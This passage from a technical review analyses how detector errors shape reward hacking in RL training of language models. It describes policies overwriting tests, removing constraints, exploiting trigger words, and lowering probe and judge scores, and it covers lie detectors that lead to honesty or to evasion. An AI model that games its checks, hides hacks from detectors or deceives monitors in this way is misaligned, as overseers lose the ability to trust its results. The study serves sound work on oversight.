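| 0.5 | Code-writing | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 81% | 95% |
| 0.5 | Self-report | 0.66 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 53% | 41% |
| 1 | Code-writing | 0.11 | 0.26 | −0.05 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | Self-report | 0.33 | 0.19 | −0.13 | 39% | 38% |

The penalised reward favours hacking on the impossible problems in all four cases. It favours honest work on the ordinary problems only in the third case, which is also the only case where hacking almost disappeared. The calculation predicts hacking less well at λ = 0.5, where the code-writing probe penalised hacks more heavily but the policies trained with it hacked more, a result Jiang and colleagues don't explain. Only five to eight runs per case continued past step 120, and individual runs differed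 widely. The prompt also told the model that printing the expected outputs counted as success, which made hacking far more common.

### Training on easier problems

Since the incentive to hack shrinks as the solve rate rises, a developer can also reduce it by choosing easier problems. Wong and colleagues tested this with three training sets of 992 problems each, which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without a detector, all runs on the hardest set hacked, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Runs with a probe or a judge also hacked less on easier problems. On the same test problems, final performance was about four percentage points higher after training on the easiest set than on the hardest.

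Easier problems might only have delayed the hacking, so the researchers extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps. Neither hacking nor performance changed much.

The reward condition explains only part of this result. Without a detector, λ is zero and hacking pays on any problem with a solve rate below 100%, so the condition favours hacking on all three sets. What changes is how strongly training reinforces the first hacks. When every response earns one of two rewards and a share p of the group earns the higher one, the GRPO advantage of a passing response is

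A = √((1 − p) / p)

In a group of 16 responses with one hack, the hack's advantage depends on how many of the 15 honest attempts pass. It is 3.87 if none pass, 1.73 if 3 pass (as they would at a solve rate of 20%), 1.00 if 7 pass (typical at 49%), and zero if all pass. Training therefore reinforces a rare hack much less on an easy problem than on a hard one.

Another of their experiments gives this explanation some support. Awarding partial credit for each test passed lowered the average advantage of the first 50 hacks, and hacking then took longer to spread after it first appeared. But the delay was not statistically significant, and the final amount of hacking was about the same. Easier problems don't always help either, and in the biography task they made hacking slightly worse when combined with a probe.

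### Exploration, learning speed and changing errors

A policy can learn a hack only if it sometimes produces one. Four of the ten runs on the easiest set never turned to hacking, although hacking would have earned a higher reward throughout. The AI research group EleutherAI also found it harder than expected to make models learn to hack through reinforcement learning, as its post *Investigating reward hacking* describes. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and it suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer hacking from one coding problem to another. Wong and colleagues also trained a Qwen 3 model, but the same hack worked on all of their problems, which may be why it spread so easily.

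The probability of an exploit may therefore be as informative as its reward. In another experiment, EleutherAI used estimates of this probability to accurately predict when a model was on track to learn an exploit, though in a scenario it calls unrealistic.

The outcome depends on how quickly the policy learns the task, because the solve rate changes during training. With the 90% detector, an honest solution that passes earns 3.2 points on average, four times as much as a hack, so training also reinforces working solutions. If the policy gets better at the task before hacks become common, honest attempts come to earn more on average than hacks. If hacks spread first, they take up more of each group and leave fewer honest solutions to learn from.

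The condition also treats hacking and honest work as separate options, when in fact an update that encourages one can change the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some hacks. The two earn the same reward, so their rewards alone can't determine which will spread. The researchers find that the share of hacks among accepted responses grows when the sum of two terms is positive:

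- **Hack bias** is never negative. It increases with the current share of hacks, because common hacks contribute more to each update.
- **Leakage** measures whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can be positive or negative, and if it is negative enough, the share of hacks falls.

Both terms depend on the current policy, so a run can move from one regime to the other. Leakage is the likely reason that hacking still took over in four of ten runs on the LeetCode task when Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack from the updates. Some of the remaining responses solved the problem but also overwrote `run_tests()`, and rewarding them reinforced the overwriting too.

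Finally, d and a can change as the policy does. If the Qwen3 235B judge's detection rate fell from 67% to 40% while its false-alarm rate stayed at 3.5%, the solve rate needed for honesty to get more reward than hacking would rise from 36% to about 64%. If J fell to zero, as it roughly did for the biography probe, no penalty would be large enough. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation after every audit, measuring the solve rate on the same responses as d and a.

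## What random errors do to learning

The condition λJ > R(1 − s) determines which behaviour earns more reward on average, but not how fast training moves towards it or where training ends. *Rate or Fate?* derives both for random errors. The paper divides responses into good ones, which deserve a reward of 1, and bad ones, which deserve 0. For a detector that cancels the reward of flagged responses, the good ones are working solutions and the bad ones are hacks that pass the tests. This comparison leaves out honest failures, so s equals 1 and the condition reduces to J > 0.

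### The gap in advantage

On average, a good response earns 1 − a and a bad one earns 1 − d, so the difference between them is d − a, or J. Subtracting the group mean leaves this difference unchanged, and GRPO then divides it by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average advantage of a good response therefore exceeds that of a bad one by

J / σ

If p is the probability that the policy's response to a given prompt is bad, the share of responses that earn a reward is q = 1 − a − Jp. Since every reward is 0 or 1, σ = √(q(1 − q)). If d = 0.9, a = 0.1 and half of the responses are bad, the gap is J/σ = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. With a perfect detector, it would be 2.

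### How the share of bad responses changes

Two more factors turn this gap into a change in p. Write the policy's preference for bad responses as its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). An average update changes z by −p(1 − p) times the gap, scaled by the learning rate η. The factor p(1 − p) is small when nearly all responses are of one kind, because the policy then has little contrast to learn from. A small change in z in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying these together gives the paper's equation for the probability of a bad response:

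dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time. As long as p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction:

- If J > 0, bad responses become steadily less likely and p approaches 0.
- If J = 0, the average update is zero and p changes only through the luck of which responses the policy happens to sample.
- If J < 0, bad responses become steadily more likely and p approaches 1.

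If every response is bad (p = 1), the policy doesn't change even with a perfect detector, because training cannot reinforce good responses that the policy never produces. With a perfect detector, learning is fastest when about half of the responses are bad.

The equation treats each prompt separately, assumes small updates, and merges all good responses into one option. When the paper allows for several kinds of good response, the sign of J still sets the direction, but the most common kind tends to displace the others.

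Because p is defined for each prompt, J should be positive on every type of problem, not just on average. Zhou and colleagues found a 49% false-alarm rate on hard problems and a 17% detection rate for a strong model's wrong answers. If both rates applied to the same problems, J would be 0.17 − 0.49 = −0.32, and training would make the policy worse at those problems.

### "Rate, not fate"

When J is positive, p approaches 0 whether J is 0.9 or 0.1. The paper summarises this as "rate, not fate": random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Since J multiplies the speed, the time needed grows roughly as 1/J, and at J = 0.5 training takes about twice as many steps. (The paper's formula gives 1/J as the ratio of the speeds, but its own example shows that 1/J is the ratio of the times.)

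The 1/J rule is only approximate because errors also change σ. Suppose a detector makes each type of error 25% of the time, so J = 0.5. According to the equation, reducing bad responses from 87% to 50% takes about 2.3 times as long as with a perfect detector, which is close to the rule's factor of two. Reducing them from 50% to 1% takes about five times as long.

False alarms cause this late slowdown. When almost every response is good, a perfect detector gives almost identical rewards, so σ is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, σ stays at about 0.43 however good the policy becomes. Late in training, p therefore falls as 1/t, compared with 1/t² when there are no false alarms.

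A run with a fixed number of steps can therefore finish with lower accuracy even if J is positive. More training would close the gap only if the errors stayed random and J stayed above zero. The equation also describes only the average update. Groups contain a handful of responses, so each run fluctuates around the predicted path, and when J is small, the fluctuations are large compared with the progress.

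### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Many training setups subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the starting model's. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with such a penalty, random errors lower the policy's final accuracy.

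Their proof uses the same quantity, J/σ. If each iteration finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the new policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(A/β), up to a common factor. The odds of a good response against a bad one are then

new odds = starting odds × exp(J / (βσ))

The new policy has a different σ, so the calculation repeats until the odds stop changing. El Mansouri and colleagues show that random errors always make the exponent smaller, because they lower J by more than they can lower σ. The policy therefore settles at a lower accuracy than it would with a perfect detector. It is still better than the starting model, because the exponent is positive whenever J is positive.

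The size of the loss, which the theorem doesn't give, depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model gives good responses 20% of the time and the detector again makes each type of error 25% of the time. With β = 1, the formula gives a final accuracy of 41%, compared with 68% for a perfect detector. With β = 0.1, both accuracies exceed 99.9%.

The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions. The claim that errors affect only the rate assumes no KL penalty and unlimited training. When *Rate or Fate?* adds a KL penalty to its equation, p also settles at a point between 0 and 1 that depends on J. For positive J, this point approaches 0 as β shrinks. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the results the same way.

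A developer who sees lower accuracy should therefore check β before extending the run. Without a penalty, more steps can recover the loss. With a fixed penalty, more steps may not be enough, but weakening the penalty can recover it. Weakening the penalty does harm if the detector is worse than chance, because the penalty then keeps p from reaching 1.

### Accuracy lost with a penalty in place

El Mansouri and colleagues also measured the loss. They used Dr. GRPO to train small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and flipped correct verdicts at random. The table shows final accuracy without the paper's proposed correction.

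| False alarms | Missed errors | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 15% | 5% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 40% | 30% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy falls with J in both models, but J doesn't predict how much accuracy a different model will lose. On MATH, a harder set of problems, errors at J = 0.3 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B but by 27.4 points for Qwen3-4B.

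Part of the loss may come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed number of epochs and no clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Because the number of epochs was fixed, the results don't show whether noise lowers the accuracy that training eventually reaches or only slows progress towards the same accuracy.

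### Coding runs at different values of J

*Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B without a KL penalty on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per prompt, and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts on the responses. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The starting model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the theory for a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time. One gives J/σ, which assumes a very large group, and the other gives the average gap in groups of eight.

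| J | False alarms | Missed errors | Final accuracy | Change in points | Gap, large group | Gap, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 2.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% | −12.6 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

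The direction of change agrees with the sign of J in every row. At J = 0 the policy barely improved, and when J was just below zero it lost almost all of its ability. For positive J, the gains follow the calculated gap for groups of eight quite closely.

The experiments support the claim about how fast the policies learn better than the claim about where they end up. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the policies still failed at least about 80% of the problems, so nobody knows whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The researchers take no position on this.

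Accuracy also collapses much faster at J = −0.1 than the equation suggests. It fell by 12.6 points, even though the gap is about a third as large as the one that produced a gain of 1.8 points. The researchers suspect that failing policies wrote longer responses, which ran past the length limit and automatically scored zero. This would have added false alarms and pushed J further below zero.

### Why missed errors cost more at the same J

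The two rows at J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed. Runs reached 16.0% when the detector rejected 70% of correct programs and 14.6% when it accepted 70% of incorrect ones.

A typical group early in training explains the difference. At 12.8% accuracy, a group of eight has about one correct program and seven incorrect ones. With 70% false alarms, the correct program gets a reward only 30% of the time, but when it does, it is the only one rewarded and has an advantage of 2.65. With 70% missed errors, the correct program always gets a reward, but so do about five of the incorrect ones, so its advantage is only about 0.58. Averaged over many groups, the detector with false alarms separates correct from incorrect programs somewhat better.

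The large-group formula exaggerates this difference. With a false-alarm rate of 70%, about 73% of groups of eight would contain no reward, and the policy learns nothing from them. Accounting for these groups reduces the first gap from 1.56 to 0.75 and the second from 0.68 to 0.60.

The paper explains the asymmetry differently, using its late-stage formulas, in which the error rate falls as 1/t² without false alarms and as 1/t with them. By these formulas, the runs without false alarms should have done better, but they did worse. The formulas also apply only once nearly all responses are good, and these runs stopped far short of that.

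A formula in the proof by El Mansouri and colleagues shows when the asymmetry reverses. The variance of the rewards is

σ² = J²p(1 − p) + (1 − p)·a(1 − a) + p·d(1 − d)

The second term comes from false alarms and grows with the share of good responses. The third comes from missed errors and grows with the share of bad ones. At equal J, missed errors therefore slow learning more when most responses are bad, and false alarms slow it more when most are good.

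*Rate or Fate?* warns that missing bad responses is especially dangerous, but when errors are random, this holds only while most responses are bad. Hacks usually start as a small minority of the responses that pass the tests. Until they make up half of those responses, random false alarms slow learning more than equally frequent missed hacks.

### Flipping whole questions or single responses

In some experiments, policies look far more tolerant of errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO, and no KL penalty. For a randomly chosen share of questions, they reversed the rewards of all four sampled responses, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the test set MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared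 with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Training failed when 50% of questions were reversed, the point at which J is zero.

Other models tolerate fewer errors. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B learned poorly even from correct rewards and coped badly with wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the same model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the equation predicts slower learning, not collapse.

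A detector is also unlikely to reverse a whole question, because it judges responses one at a time and would have to flag every legitimate response and miss every hack. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared whole-question reversals with errors on individual responses. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with 16 responses per prompt, scored each response by the share of three unit tests it passed, and reversed 10% of the test results in four ways. The table shows the best score on 90 validation problems, measured with the correct tests.

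| What the errors reverse | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All results for the whole group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All results for a single response | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| A single result | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while errors in individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but the pattern was the same in both models. The larger drops suggest that errors in individual responses noticeably worsen the final result, at least in runs of this length. This is contrary to Lv and colleagues, who had argued, without reporting a test, that such errors would only slow training and barely affect where it ends up.

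The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens to a share e of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2e)A, which keeps the correct sign as long as e is below one half. Independent errors on individual responses also multiply the average reward difference by 1 − 2e, but they create differences between responses that should receive the same reward.

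Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct. If the detector accepts all of them, or wrongly rejects all of them, every advantage is zero. But if it wrongly rejects each response with a probability of 10%, it will reject at least one in 81% of such groups. If it rejects exactly one, that response has an advantage of −3.87, and training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. These pushes tend to cancel out over many groups, but they add noise, and groups in which every response is correct become more common as the policy improves.

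Plesner and colleagues also tested higher error rates for whole groups with Qwen3 8B. The best score fell by 0.4 points at 20%, 2.1 at 30%, 8.3 at 40% and 30.1 at 50%. They varied the rates of the two errors separately, but the results provide little evidence about which error is worse because they applied each error to whole groups. Under that design, swapping the two rates leaves the advantages of correct and incorrect programs unchanged.

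None of these experiments shows that a detector with an error rate of 40% is good enough. Training tolerated the most error when each error reversed a whole group and the researchers drew the errors at random, which left the policy nothing to exploit. Lv and colleagues found that training tolerated less error from reward models, whose errors are not random. On open-ended questions, policies trained with a 75% accurate reward model did almost as well as those trained with an 85% accurate one, but those trained with a 65% accurate one did clearly worse.

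### Improvement from random rewards

In the run with 40% of questions reversed, the policy improved quickly even though, at the starting accuracy of 5%, about 93% of the rewarded responses were wrong. Lv and colleagues suspected that responses with wrong answers still contained useful reasoning, so they trained the model with a reward for 40 phrases such as "we know that", without checking any answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the responses grew too long to finish.

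A reward that carries no information can appear to work. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so the equation predicts no improvement on average. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

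Researchers disagree about the cause. Gupta and Joshi set out three explanations:

- Clipping treats increases and decreases in probability differently. This may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in a style that resembles code, which happens to help Qwen models with maths.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
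- Strong models may benefit more in general. A third group of researchers calculated that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning, and they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random rewards also helped on some logic tasks, which is further evidence that memorised test problems don't fully explain the gains. The gains depended on how well the model already suited the task. Training may therefore bring out an ability the model already has, with little help from the reward.

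Wrong answer keys can mislead in a similar way. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), policies trained on noisy answers ended up 8–10% less accurate than those trained on correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of only 9 points on MATH-500 even when every answer was wrong. But rewarding correct formatting alone did at least as well, so the answer key contributed nothing useful. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar effect at an error rate of 50%, where their model still improved from 48.7% to 59.9%, probably in part because the penalty for failing to produce a code block remained correct.

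A rise in benchmark accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a detector works, since accuracy could rise just as much with a detector whose J = 0. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparison runs that use random rewards or reward only format, as well as tests on benchmarks newer than the model. The closest equivalent for a hack detector is a run that flags the same share of responses at random. The developer should compare that run with the one using the real detector, on audited hacking rates as well as accuracy.

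## Missed hacks that follow a pattern

Outside simulations, detectors tend to catch some kinds of hack reliably and miss others. The penalty then removes the kinds they catch, while the kinds they miss keep their full reward and make up a growing share of the remaining hacks.

### How selection lowers the detection rate

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 responses to a programming problem are hacks. The detector always flags the 19 that overwrite the tests and never flags the one that uses a subtler trick, so the detection rate d is 95%. A flag cancels the reward, and there are no false alarms. In a simplified model of training, each round doubles the odds of a response that earns the reward relative to one that doesn't. On a problem that the policy never solves, the shares change as follows.

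| Round | Caught kind | Missed kind | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 54% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 20% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 51% | 2% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 80% | 0.5% |

The detector hasn't changed, but the share of responses it flags falls from 1.9% to 0.4%, so a developer who looks only at the flags would conclude that hacking is disappearing. If the detector instead missed 5% of all hacks at random, hacks would still make up only about 3% of responses after 12 rounds.

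Missed hacks spread less on a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time. The detection rate falls just as fast, but correct solutions earn the same reward as the missed hacks and start out 200 times as common. Under the doubling rule that ratio never changes, so missed hacks level off at about 0.5% of responses. But a real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a hack that spreads on hard problems can carry over to easier ones.

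The condition for honest work to pay better must therefore hold for each kind of hack separately. If the detector flags a share d_k of hacks of kind k, the condition is

λ(d_k − a) > R(1 − s)

For a kind of hack that the detector never flags, the left side is −λa, so no penalty is large enough. If there are any false alarms, raising the penalty increases the hack's advantage over honest work, because it lowers the average reward for honest work and leaves the hack's reward unchanged.

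### Planted errors in arithmetic tasks

Egashira and colleagues tested patterned errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check every answer to these sums, so the researchers could control the errors by planting mistakes in the checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with four responses per problem. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy, and the researchers chose the difficulty so that training with a correct checker would raise accuracy to about 90%.

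Some of the faulty checkers accepted wrong answers at random. Others accepted any answer close enough to the right one, or any response that contained a chosen word. The table shows how often the trained models solved a new problem on one attempt.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20%, at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| 50%, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
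| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those within 100% of the right answer | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sort the results into three outcomes:

- **Delay:** accuracy lags behind a run with a correct checker but ends at a similar level. Random errors mostly had this effect, as did wrongly rejected answers, even when the rejections followed a pattern.
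- **Plateau:** accuracy improves but levels off well below that of a run with a correct checker. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" had this effect.
- **Collapse:** accuracy eventually falls, usually to a very low level. Accepting "python" had this effect.

When the checker accepted near misses, both models learned to get close to the right answer, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer was close enough to earn the reward. Almost all responses in a group then had the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from. Accuracy didn't collapse, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it right.

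The two words had different effects because each led to a different way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a Python program, followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output. Training reinforced this habit over calculation, and accuracy fell far below that of the untrained model.

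The same three outcomes appeared in repeated runs and in OLMo3-32B, a much larger model.

### Why a low initial error rate can end in collapse

To predict which patterns cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues use two measurements that a developer can take before training. One is the initial trigger frequency, the share of the untrained policy's responses that contain the pattern. The other is the conditional advantage, which measures whether responses with the pattern tend to be better or worse than average:

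C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain pattern t

Here A* is the GRPO advantage each response would have with a correct checker. For example, in a group of four responses with one correct answer, the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. C is then 1.73 if only the correct response contains the pattern, and −0.58 if only one of the wrong responses does.

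The researchers tested the two measurements on 51 three-word phrases, training OLMo3-7B separately for each one. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses. Four of the phrases show the range of results.

| Phrase that earns the reward | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt without answering |
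| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in mostly correct sums |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in mostly correct sums |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

A common pattern with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause a collapse, because rewarding it reinforces behaviour that conflicts with the task. A rare one tends to disappear, because correct answers spread and most don't contain it. Patterns with a positive conditional advantage usually cause a plateau, even if they start out rare, because they spread along with the correct answers.

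A checker's initial error rate can be misleading. Because the phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses, the checker wrongly accepted roughly 13–15% of wrong answers at the start, which gives a Youden's index J of about 0.85. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of only 0.5, yet the same model reached 87% accuracy with it. The initial error rate measures how often the policy already produces the pattern, but not how much the policy gains by producing it more often.

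Reducing the error rate can make the outcome worse. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it covered only answers above the right one or only answers below it. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suspect that the one-sided range trained the models to overestimate or underestimate.

The effect also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models didn't affect it. Other patterns are hard to produce on purpose. When the checker accepted any response within a certain length range, the error only delayed most runs.

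A detector can discourage a kind of hack without catching every instance. When the checker rewarded "python" in only 80% of cases, the models learned slowly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting the word and did almost as well as with a correct checker. Average rewards would not have predicted this, because a response with "python" still earned about 0.5 at the start, while an ordinary attempt earned about 0.2. This is probably because a correct answer earned 1 every time, so training reinforced correct answers more strongly than responses with the word.

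Using a correct checker on some steps also helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These are planted errors in a simple task, but similar collapses occur with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained on maths problems against a language-model judge. Five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto one kind of worthless response that the judge accepted. The other five used the same judge and did not collapse, so the judge's weakness alone did not determine the outcome.

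### Real detectors compared with simulated ones

Wong and colleagues' simulated detectors allow a comparison between random errors and the errors of real detectors on the same task. Their simulated detector with 70% accuracy had a J of 0.4. The Qwen3 235B judge had a J of about 0.64 before training, yet it suppressed hacking no better than the simulated detector.

According to the earlier calculation of average rewards, the judge should have done much better. It probably fell short mainly because its error rates rose during training. In the first three runs, its accuracy fell by 43%.

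Three other judges, not used in those runs, lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same policies' responses. So policies that learned to lower one judge's score also lowered the others'. A second judge may therefore help less than its standalone accuracy suggests, though the researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might change this result.

In the runs with a probe, hacking first became common through mistakes that the probe already made at the start, as in the two-hack example. The policies learned to lower the probe's score further only later. The probe trained on hacks from the same task kept hacking low, but the policies still learned to lower its score in runs with new random seeds.

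The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of patterned errors, because the real detectors also differed from the simulated ones in how their errors were split between missed hacks and false alarms. But the judge caught a similar share of hacks to the simulated detector with 70% accuracy and raised fewer false alarms, so this difference should have favoured the judge.

### A penalty that leaves only undetected hacks

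Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observed the selection process directly. They trained Qwen3-8B in *Countdown-Code*, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can also edit the test that checks its answer. After some preparatory training on examples, 4.7% of its responses were hacks:

- **Trivial tests** (2.0%) replace the test with one that always passes.
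- **Removed constraints** (1.6%) delete the check that each number appears exactly once.
- **Changed problems** (0.8%) substitute easier numbers and solve those.
- **Other hacks** make up the remaining 0.4%.

The detector flagged every trivial test and nothing else, so its initial detection rate was about 43%. Without a penalty, most responses became trivial tests. With a penalty, trivial tests disappeared, but the policy removed the constraint in about 26% of responses, and the detection rate fell to zero. The size of the penalty made little difference, as expected, because the penalty never applied to removing the constraint.

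A developer using this detector would probably have chosen the policy trained with the penalty, even though 28% of its responses were hacks. Ward and colleagues ranked the trained policies by training reward and number of flagged hacks, the measurements such a developer would have. The penalty ranked best among the standard methods.

The same pattern appeared in six toy tasks with SmolLM2-135M, a very small model. In one task, the model answered questions about everyday objects and earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The detector flagged three such words but not "indeed", and under the penalty the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, almost all the hacks that remained under either penalties or screening were of the kind the detector missed. Screening removes the incentive to avoid a flag by failing, but training can still reinforce missed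 hacks.

Ward and colleagues propose using the detector without changing the reward. Their method adds two small sets of parameters to the model. An ordinary response updates both sets, while a flagged response updates only one, which the developer deletes after training. Before the deletion, the model in *Countdown-Code* used trivial tests in up to 38% of responses. Afterwards, only 1.6% of its responses were hacks of any kind, and it solved more problems than it had at the start. The undetected kinds never spread during training, probably because the policy was already earning the reward with trivial tests and had little to gain from another hack.

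Deleting parameters can remove useful skills along with the hacking, and the method works only if what the model learns from flagged hacks also covers the unflagged ones. In one toy task, swapping the hacks that the detector caught and missed left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. The researchers chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

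### Lie detectors that led to honesty or evasion

Training against a detector with blind spots can lead to honesty as well as evasion. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) compared settings that led to different outcomes. They built a set of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an executive asks a company's app whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the app's own log.

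A probe trained on 5% of the examples flagged suspected lies in the rest. Simulated labellers then chose between each pair of answers, valuing an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Under the researchers' choice rule, labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The same rule implies that they preferred a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time, although the paper reports 5%. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these choices.

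By this rule, labellers favour the truth on average once the detector catches more than about 38% of lies. But the policy can still do better than telling the truth if it finds lies that the detector misses. Three factors determined whether it did:

- **Exploration:** GRPO samples new responses from the policy, which can discover missed lies and produce more of them. Some of these runs ended with over 85% of responses deceptive. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.
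- **Detection rate:** GRPO produced honest policies when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, which left fewer missed ones to discover.
- **KL penalty:** GRPO also produced honest policies when a strong enough KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting model.

When the detector's errors follow a pattern, a weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further towards the hacks the detector misses. This result conflicts with the advice to weaken the penalty when random errors lower accuracy. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error dominates should therefore audit for missed hacks before weakening the penalty.

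Unlike the detector in ordinary training against a hack detector, the lie detector influenced only the labels used to train a separate reward model, and it read the original model's activations rather than those of the policy being trained. The policy therefore couldn't lower the detector's score by changing its own activations. The starting model had also been trained to be honest, which probably made honest outcomes more likely.

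### Leaky tests that the policy did not exploit

Missed errors can also follow a pattern without spreading. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 of these problems. Some runs used the original tests, and others used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

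The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on new problems the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely, according to Zhang's analysis. Among the programs that the original tests rewarded, the share that failed the extra tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. About half of these failures were real bugs, and the rest had other causes, such as faulty extra tests.

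Training for longer didn't change this. Zhang trained two other small models, one DeepSeek and one Llama, for 800 steps, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow in either. The evidence is strong for the DeepSeek model but weak for the Llama model, where the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points over the run.

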